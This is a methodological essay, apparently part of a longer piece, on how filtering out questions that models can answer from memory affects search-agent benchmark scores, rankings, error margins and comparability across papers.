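A filtered score may not show when a method makes a model fail questions it could have answered from memory, because filtering removes those questions. A filtered comparison can therefore rank a method first even though it would give users fewer correct answers.

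### Comparing agents with different backbones

Filtering can also shrink the gap between two agents' scores. Suppose two agents differ only in how many questions their backbones can answer from memory, 40% for one and 20% for the other. With tools, each agent correctly answers 95% of the questions its backbone can answer from memory and half of the rest.

| | Knows 40% | Knows 20% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
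| Score on the full set | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Raw gain | 28 points | 39 points | −11 points |
| Filtered score | 50% | 50% | None |

The two agents search equally well, but one knows more, so it has the higher score and the lower raw gain. Ranking by score would make it look like the better searcher, and ranking by raw gain would make it look like the worse one. Only the filtered scores are equal, matching the agents' equal search ability.

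The gap on the full set is the difference in *c* multiplied by (*a*<sub>K</sub> − *a*<sub>U</sub>), and it can be large on older question sets. *DeepStress* (2026) tested 11 model configurations closed-book on HotpotQA. Accuracy ranged from 19% for DR-Tulu, an open research agent, to 69% for OpenAI's gpt-5-mini at high reasoning effort. With the accuracies in the example, that 50-point difference would produce a gap of 22.5 points on the full set. On BrowseComp-Plus, none of the 11 scored above 2% closed-book, so a filter based on those results would change almost nothing.

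The same model can also appear to know more when it reasons for longer. In *DeepStress*, gpt-5-mini answered 61% of the HotpotQA questions at low effort and 69% at high effort. Some of an agent's improvement at higher effort may therefore come from memory.

Filtering can close the gap between two agents or reverse their ranking. If the agent that can answer 20% of the questions from memory solved 58% of the rest, it would score 65.4% on the full set and still trail the other agent's 68%. On the questions left after filtering, it would lead 58% to 50%.

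### Different backbones leave different questions

The example assumes that the unknown questions are equally hard for both agents. In practice, questions that both a weak and a strong model fail closed-book are probably about more obscure facts than questions that only the weak model fails. So if each agent is tested only on the questions its own backbone fails closed-book, the agent with the stronger backbone gets a harder test.

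*EarthRecord* (2026) is a benchmark about land change in four decades of satellite images. On its 153 "computable" questions, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 68.6% closed-book and 91.1% with the satellite record, while GPT-6.1 Terra averaged 38.1% and 89.8%. Their final scores are almost equal, but their raw gains are 22.5 and 51.7 points.

Suppose each model still correctly answered every question it already knew. Claude would then have solved 72% of the questions it didn't know and Terra 84%, which makes Terra look much better at using the record. But Claude's percentage covers about 48 questions and Terra's about 95. If Claude's 48 are the hardest questions and include all of Terra's mistakes, Terra would score only 68% on them, slightly below Claude's 72%.

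A shared filtered set removes this problem, but it can still favour one agent. Tao and colleagues found that, with all the tools, o3 led GPT-5 by 37.6% to 35.4% on the full set, but by only 26.9% to 26.3% on the hard questions. The formula predicts this narrowing because o3 answered more questions from memory. Without search, o3 scored 15.1% on the full set and GPT-5 scored 10.3%.

The hard questions exclude every question that o3 answered without search, but GPT-5 could still answer 2.8% of them without search. This gave GPT-5 a small advantage, because the filter tested o3's memory and not GPT-5's.

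### Scores on LiveBrowseComp

Replacing a benchmark's questions with new ones should, like filtering, reduce how much a model can answer from memory, but it also changes the test in other ways. *LiveBrowseComp* compared 11 models on BrowseComp and on its own 335 recent questions, using the same agent and tools throughout. The table gives average accuracy over four attempts.

The last column estimates how much of each drop in score could come from removing known questions. Removing them lowers an agent's score most if it had answered all of them correctly, in which case the drop is *c* · (1 − *A*) / (1 − *c*). The estimates use closed-book results on BrowseComp-Plus, which cover six of the models, and count a question as known if the model answered it correctly at least once in four closed-book attempts.

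| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Fall | Most that known questions could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 | – |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 | 11.2 |
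| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 | 9.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 | 31.8 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 | – |

Scores fell by 13.8 to 35.8 points, with an average fall of 28.6. *LiveBrowseComp* reports a range of roughly 25 to 40 points in its summary, but the scores of both DeepSeek models fell by less than 25 and no model's score fell by 40.

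The loss of known questions could explain almost all of MiniMax M2.5's fall in score. It could explain less than half of the fall for each of the other five models with an estimate, and less than a third for GLM 5.1. Even with a perfect closed-book filter, GLM 5.1 would have scored at least 58.3% on BrowseComp, far above its 33.9% on the new questions. Known questions may explain more of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fall than estimated, because the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning in the closed-book test.

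Something else must therefore account for much of the difference. One possible cause is partial knowledge that guides an agent's searches even on questions its backbone model can't answer from memory. Models would have less of this knowledge about obscure recent events. This explanation would fit the claim in *LiveBrowseComp* that agents depend on memory, although using memory to guide a search is different from answering without one.

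The number of steps agents took gives this view some support. On BrowseComp, agents finished a noticeable group of questions in very few steps, as if they were only confirming an answer they already knew. That group largely disappeared on LiveBrowseComp. But an agent can also finish quickly because the right page is easy to find, rather than because it remembers the answer.

The new questions may also be harder for agents to research, even though people's solve rates were similar, because the one search service all the agents used may cover obscure recent events poorly. New questions also stop agents from finding leaked answers online, at least for a while, whereas a closed-book filter does not.

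### Did the ranking change?

*LiveBrowseComp* argues that scores on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance on new questions. Among the seven open models, GLM 5.1 ranked first on BrowseComp but third on LiveBrowseComp. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from last among all 11 models to sixth.

The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The scores in the table give 0.77 for the first pair instead of 0.74.

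Much of the difference comes from DeepSeek-V3.2. Without it, BrowseComp's correlation with LiveBrowseComp rises to 0.92, while its correlation with BrowseComp-ZH stays about the same, at 0.86. For the other ten models, BrowseComp therefore predicted the order on the new questions at least as well as on the Chinese ones.

DeepSeek-V3.2 may be the kind of model that older benchmarks underrate, one that knows less but searches well, so it shouldn't be dismissed as an anomaly. But a single model can't show how common this is. With only 11 models, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.2 to 0.9, which includes 0.87.

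*LiveBrowseComp* also reports that the gap between the highest and lowest scores among open models shrank from 16.6 points on BrowseComp to 10.3 on LiveBrowseComp. The paper attributes this to the removal of differences in knowledge, as in the example of two backbones that search equally well.

This result also depends on DeepSeek-V3.2, which had the lowest BrowseComp score. Without it, the gap grows slightly, from 9.0 points on BrowseComp to 10.3 on LiveBrowseComp. Lower scores also leave less room for differences in points. The worst open model scored 76% as high as the best on BrowseComp and 73% as high on LiveBrowseComp, so the models were proportionally no closer together.

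### Fewer questions and wider margins

A filtered score is less precise than a full one because it is based on fewer questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*) for a model that gets a share *s* of *n* independent questions right. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score.

If the benchmark in the first example has 1,000 questions, the full score of 68% has a margin of error of 2.9 points. Filtering leaves 600 questions and a score of 50%, with a margin of error of 4.0 points. The margin grows mostly because there are fewer questions, and partly because the score is closer to 50%, where the margin is widest for a given number of questions.

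Filtering can leave a small set with too few questions to give a precise score. In *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared giving a model an entire long text with retrieving only the parts that seem relevant. They first removed every question that GPT-4o could answer without the text, which cut their sample from Natural Questions from 109 questions to 22. A score of 50% on 22 questions has a margin of error of about 21 points.

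The question sets were then expanded to about ten times their original size before filtering. Natural Questions now had 1,109 questions, of which 373 remained after filtering, and the margin fell to about 5 points. Across all 12 question sets, 13,628 of 19,188 questions remained.

A comparison of two methods on the same questions can be more precise than their separate margins of error suggest. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences. This removes the variation caused by some questions being harder for both methods. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends the paired method for general use.

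Pairing also shows that a wider gap after filtering is not necessarily stronger evidence. In the earlier example of two agents on one backbone, the better agent solves 60 more of the 1,000 questions. Suppose the better agent alone solves 120 of the unknown questions, the other alone solves 60, and their results on the known questions are identical. The gap is 6 points, give or take 2.6, on the full set and 10 points, give or take 4.3, on the 600 questions left after filtering. The gap and its margin of error grow by almost the same factor because the same 180 questions separate the agents in both cases.

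Two results from Li and colleagues show how the number of surviving questions affects what a reader can conclude:

| | Natural Questions | Coursera |
|---|---|---|
| Questions before filtering | 1,109 | 172 |
| Questions after filtering | 373 | 54 |
| Solved only with the entire text | 75 | 10 |
| Solved only with retrieval | 24 | 4 |
| Lead of the entire text | 13.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Margin of error on the lead | 5.0 points | 13.3 points |

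The leads are similar in size. The lead on Natural Questions is clear, but the one on Coursera, a set of questions about online courses, could be due to chance.

Filtering also changes the weight of each set in a combined score. The four Wikipedia-based multi-document sets made up 41% of the questions before the filter and 31% afterwards, because GPT-4o could answer many of their questions from memory. The entire text led by 12.5 points on those sets and by 5.0 on the other eight. Its overall lead on the remaining questions was 7.3 points, but would have been 8.0 if each group had kept its original weight. Li and colleagues did not report unfiltered scores, so the filter's full effect on the comparison is unknown.

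Miller also calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a comparison needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. With 198 questions, the smallest difference it could detect with the same probability is 13.2 points with one attempt at each question and 7.5 points with ten.

More attempts per question reduce only the variation between a model's own answers to the same question, so they can't make up for having too few questions. If questions are spread evenly from very easy to very hard, making four attempts at each question instead of one halves the variance of a model's score, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

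Under Miller's assumptions, LiveBrowseComp's 335 questions, with four attempts at each, could reliably detect differences of about 7 points or more. The top four models are within 3.2 points of one another, so their order is uncertain. GPT-5.4 overtook Seed 2.0 by 1.7 points on the new questions, which could easily be due to chance. Seed's fall from 77.3% to 41.5% is far too large to be due to chance.

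## Why filtered results from different papers are hard to compare

Two papers can both report agents' results on filtered HotpotQA but use largely different questions. The questions left after filtering depend on the filter model, the prompt, the number of attempts, the grading and the removal rule, and these rarely all match between papers.

### One benchmark, many filtered sets

The number of questions a filter removes can depend heavily on the model used. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) sorted questions from three multi-hop sets by whether each of four models could answer them from memory. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o could answer about 63% of the questions, a Llama model 39%, a Mistral model 29% and a Qwen model 23%.

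Out of 100 such questions, a filter based on the Qwen model would keep about 77, and one based on GPT-4o would keep about 37. At least 40 of the 77 would therefore be missing from the GPT-4o set. The problem is smaller on MuSiQue, where GPT-4o answered about 32% of the questions from memory and the Qwen model answered less than 8%.

Papers also grade answers differently. In *Hi-Q* (2026), which presents a method for refining search queries, GPT-4o-mini scored 29.4% on closed-book HotpotQA by exact match and 39.7% by word overlap. Chou and colleagues used the newer GPT-4.1-mini, counted any response containing the reference answer as correct, and removed 37.6% of HotpotQA. The newer model may know more, or the looser matching may have given it more credit, and the published totals are not enough to separate these effects.

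Some filters test what an agent does instead of what its backbone can answer from memory. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) left the search tool on and removed a question if agents answered it correctly within three attempts without searching. An agent that usually searches, even when its backbone could answer from memory, will rarely trigger this rule. Two agents with the same backbone could therefore produce different filtered sets.

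The same study also removed questions with doubtful answers, such as one about who developed the CPU. An agent could get full credit for answering "John von Neumann", while GPT-4.1-mini declined to answer because its information did not identify a single developer. A paper that used the same closed-book filter without this check would keep the question.

Researchers often take a sample after filtering, which makes their final question sets differ even more. Chou and colleagues sampled 200 HotpotQA questions at each of three levels, defined by the number of supporting documents. Even with simple random sampling, two teams that each draw 600 questions from the same filtered set of 4,000 will have only about 90 in common.

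Sometimes the description is too brief for anyone to rebuild the set. Reflection AI, for instance, describes its filter model only as "a model".

### When the filter uses one agent's backbone

A filter can also favour one agent over another. Suppose the backbones of agents A and B can each answer 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions from memory, and 150 of these questions are the same for both. With tools, each agent correctly answers 95% of its backbone's 300 questions and half of the other 700, so both score 63.5% on the full set.

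A researcher now filters the benchmark with A's backbone. This removes all 300 questions that A can answer from memory but only 150 of those that B can. On the remaining 700 questions, A scores 50%. B scores 59.6% because it can still answer 150 of them from memory.

| Questions removed | Questions left | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Those A knows | 700 | 50.0% | 59.6% |
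| Those B knows | 700 | 59.6% | 50.0% |
| Those both know | 850 | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Those either knows | 550 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

B's false lead equals the share of the remaining questions that B can answer from memory, multiplied by the 45-point difference between its accuracy on those questions and on the others. The lead therefore depends on how many questions both backbones can answer from memory. It would be 3.2 points if there were 250 such questions and 19.3 points if there were none.

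If a paper names its filter model, readers can predict the direction of this error. Filtering with the backbone of the developer's own agent puts that agent at a disadvantage, so a lead over agents with other backbones is more convincing, whereas filtering with a rival's backbone gives the developer's agent an unearned advantage.

A panel of filter models can cause the same problem in a milder form. All three models that Moharir and colleagues used to filter RECON were also tested on the final benchmark. When given the whole case file, GPT-5.1 answered 20.3% of the remaining questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 22.4%. Of the two, only GPT-5.1 was on the panel, so the filter may have removed more of the questions that it could guess. But the gap is too small to support much of a conclusion. GPT-5.1 was ahead on the benchmark's main score, which gives partial credit, and the researchers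 treat systems this close as indistinguishable.

Earlier work on language tests provides stronger evidence. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four test sets with 18 models. Two of the sets test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and the other two are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The researchers trained many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of each example, removed the examples that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process.

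Phang and colleagues found that stronger filter models left questions that were harder for all the tested models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on one full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. A tested model did much worse when it shared a pretrained base with the filter model. The ranking of tested models changed with the choice of filter model even when the researchers ignored those cases.

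Some of that instability could be noise, because the scores on two of the sets fell to a narrow range just above chance, where a few questions can change a model's rank. These filters also used internal representations rather than closed-book answers, so the effect may be larger or smaller on search benchmarks. But the filter model is at the same disadvantage as in the example of A and B.

Removing every question that either backbone can answer from memory makes A and B tie again, but it leaves only 550 questions, which raises the margin of error on each score from 3.0 to 4.2 points. The set also shrinks when another backbone is added to the comparison. If a third backbone could answer 75 of the remaining questions from memory, only 475 would be left, and the scores of A and B would need recalculating.

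The questions that remain after filtering are also likely to be harder to research. *PAIRS* (2025), a study of when a model needs retrieval, found that a model using retrieval did substantially better on questions it had already answered without retrieval than on the rest. Knowing the answer probably helped, but *PAIRS* also describes these questions as generally simpler. A set that excludes everything any leading model knows will therefore over-represent obscure facts, and may be a poor measure of how agents handle ordinary requests.

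Removing just the 150 questions that both backbones know keeps 850 questions and also gives a tie, but only because A and B know the same number of questions.

### Filtered training questions and unfiltered test questions

A paper may filter only some of its questions. Zheng and colleagues filtered their training questions by making ten closed-book attempts at each. They argued that without this check, a model might seem to complete research tasks while relying on what it already knew. The same argument applies to test questions, but they tested DeepResearcher on 512 random questions from each of six ordinary development sets and on all 125 questions from Bamboogle, a small multi-hop set.

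The table gives their results, graded by a judge model. The closed-book baseline reasons in writing but has no outside information. Search-o1 can search the web but was not trained for this task.

| Test set | Closed-book baseline | Search-o1 with web search | DeepResearcher | Lead over Search-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.0% | 55.1% | 61.9% | 6.8 |
| TriviaQA | 48.2% | 69.5% | 85.0% | 15.5 |
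| HotpotQA | 27.9% | 42.4% | 64.3% | 21.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.3% | 37.7% | 66.6% | 28.9 |
| MuSiQue | 7.4% | 19.7% | 29.3% | 9.6 |
| Bamboogle | 21.6% | 53.6% | 72.8% | 19.2 |
| PopQA | 15.0% | 43.4% | 52.7% | 9.3 |

These results are good evidence that the trained agent, DeepResearcher, answers more questions correctly than Search-o1 with web access. It also leads on the last three sets in the table, which supplied no training questions, so it did not merely learn the style of its training sets.

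The results do not show how much of each score came from search. On TriviaQA, the closed-book baseline answered 48.2% of questions correctly, and DeepResearcher's reported score was 85.0%. If both used the same backbone, and DeepResearcher also correctly answered every question the baseline got right, then it solved about 71% of the rest, which would be its filtered score. That score could be higher if DeepResearcher missed some of the questions the baseline got right.

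These results also don't show where DeepResearcher's lead over Search-o1 came from. Suppose the two agents did equally well on the TriviaQA questions that the baseline failed, and DeepResearcher correctly answered every question that the baseline got right. Search-o1 would then trail by the full 15.5 points if it correctly answered only 68% of the questions that the baseline got right. This is plausible, since the *NoteVQA* agent kept 69% of its known answers. In that case, training would have taught DeepResearcher to keep the answers it already knew rather than to find more new ones.

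This cannot be the full explanation for 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. DeepResearcher's lead on each is larger than the baseline's entire closed-book score, so at least some of the lead must come from questions that the baseline failed.

Training may also have let the model answer more questions from memory, as it did in a run by Tang and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues do not report a closed-book score for their trained model, so some of its gain could come from memory.

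The comparison with other trained agents is less certain. The paper's largest reported lead over agents that learnt to search a fixed collection or Wikipedia is 7.2 points on Bamboogle, or nine questions out of 125. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the lead over the best of these agents is 0.8 points, or about four questions out of 512.

Readers can roughly compare scores on ordinary test sets with those in earlier papers. The researchers could also have reported a filtered score with little extra computation. Ten closed-book attempts at each of the 3,197 test questions would take about 32,000 short responses, and they had already collected at least 800,000 for the training questions they kept.

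### How filters expire

A filter can stop working even if the questions stay the same. BrowseComp's writers screened its questions against the models of early 2025, but a year later a typical strong model could answer at least a fifth of them closed-book, given four attempts. *LiveBrowseComp* explains that a fixed benchmark gradually becomes easier as successive models absorb the knowledge it requires.

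Scores from different years therefore reflect both better search and greater knowledge. For example, if A's backbone knew the answers to none of a benchmark's questions, A would score 50%. With a newer backbone that knew the answers to 22% of them, it would score 59.9% without searching any better.

One response is to renew the benchmark. Wang and colleagues plan to repeat their closed-book test of EvoBrowseComp each year and, at the same time, generate new questions from more recent facts. They consider more frequent updates impractical because fresh facts are scarce and generating questions is expensive. The first edition took about 40,000 GPU hours, or 50 for each of its 800 questions, along with about 57,000 searches and 64,000 page visits.

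Renewing the questions keeps them current but makes scores from different editions hard to compare. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% on the first English edition. If a later model scores 50% on the second, that model may be a better agent, or the new questions may be easier.

Running some older models on the new edition would help. Suppose Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 40% on it. The new questions would evidently be harder for that model, but part of the difference could come from its outdated knowledge of the people and organisations involved. This would affect a newer model less, so adding six points to the newer model's score to make up for the harder edition would probably be too generous.

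Researchers could also compare old and new models on the questions that appear in both editions. However, the newer models have had a year to learn the answers, and the yearly check removes a question only if most of the tested models know the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* archives its question sets, which allows others to repeat an old test but does not prevent newer models from learning the answers.

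### Different limits on the agents

Two benchmarks with recent questions can still rank the same models differently for reasons unrelated to what the models know. On LiveBrowseComp, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 38.3% and the older DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 37.6%. On EvoBrowseComp, V4-Pro scored lower than V3.2, with 16.5% against 23.0% on the English questions and 15.0% against 30.5% on the Chinese ones.

The limits on the agents may explain much of this. *LiveBrowseComp* allowed 250 steps and 256,000 tokens per question, while Wang and colleagues allowed 40 tool calls and 128,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues found that many of the DeepSeek-V4 runs had exceeded the limit on tool calls.

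They then varied the reasoning effort of the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At its maximum setting, it exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%. At a lower setting, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and scored 34.5%. This 18-point difference is more than twice the largest change between unfiltered and filtered scores for any of the six methods Chou and colleagues compared.

A shared search environment removes some of these differences. On BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues gave two agents the same documents and BM25 search tool. Search-R1, an open agent, scored 3.86%, and GPT-5 scored 55.9%. The search tool cannot explain that gap, but differences in the models' knowledge could still explain some of it.

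### Reporting results that others can use

The easiest improvement is to publish a list of the questions that remain after filtering. For a public set such as HotpotQA, a file of question identifiers would let another team run its agent on the same test. The team would still have to check how many of the questions its own backbone model can answer from memory.

Researchers who create a new benchmark have to release the actual questions, as *LiveBrowseComp*, Wang and colleagues, and Moharir and colleagues all do. Releasing them makes comparison possible, but it also means that agents can find the questions online and developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident.

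Researchers can also report full and filtered results together. Chou and colleagues did so for six methods, and at their reported rates, the runs on 1,800 unfiltered questions cost about $31 in total. An agent that takes hundreds of steps per question would cost far more. However, if the filtered questions are a subset of the full set, researchers can calculate both scores from one run at no extra cost. Using one run also avoids the uncertainty of comparing two separate samples.

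*Hi-Q* reports closed-book scores beside its main results instead of filtering questions. A reader can calculate the raw gain over the closed-book score, but not the agent's accuracy on questions the model can't answer from memory. *Hi-Q* argues that its gains do not come from memory, because the closed-book scores are far lower and all the methods in its main comparison use the same model to answer. Sharing a model makes the ranking more credible, but does not show how much memory contributed to any one score.

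Publishing closed-book records for each question would be more useful. Each record would give the exact model version, the prompt, the grading method, and the number of correct responses out of the number of attempts. If these records and the agents' results on each question were public for A and B, anyone could remove the questions that either backbone knows and see that the two agents are equally good. To add a third agent to the comparison, its developers would only need to publish the same data.

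The records would be easy to produce, but publishing the full responses would put more copies of the correct answers online, so releasing only the counts is safer. Records made with different prompts would also not be fully comparable. Published examples are hard to find. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* gives totals for each model, which show how much the models differ but not on which questions.

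A fixed, dated panel of filter models would help most when many teams need a common test. Moharir and colleagues come close to this by naming their three filter models and fixing the version of each, so a provider's later updates cannot change the results. If several teams applied one such panel to HotpotQA with the same prompt and removal rule, they would keep nearly the same questions.

Any fixed panel of models will go out of date, and a company may withdraw a model that others need to repeat the filter. Models with downloadable weights avoid the withdrawal problem. Leaving the backbones under test out of the panel would also make it fairer, though those backbones might then be able to answer more of the remaining questions from memory.

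When a new panel replaces an old one, the benchmark's maintainers could put the panel's date in the name of each question set. They could also ask teams to report scores on both sets for a year, so readers can see how much of any change in score comes from the questions.
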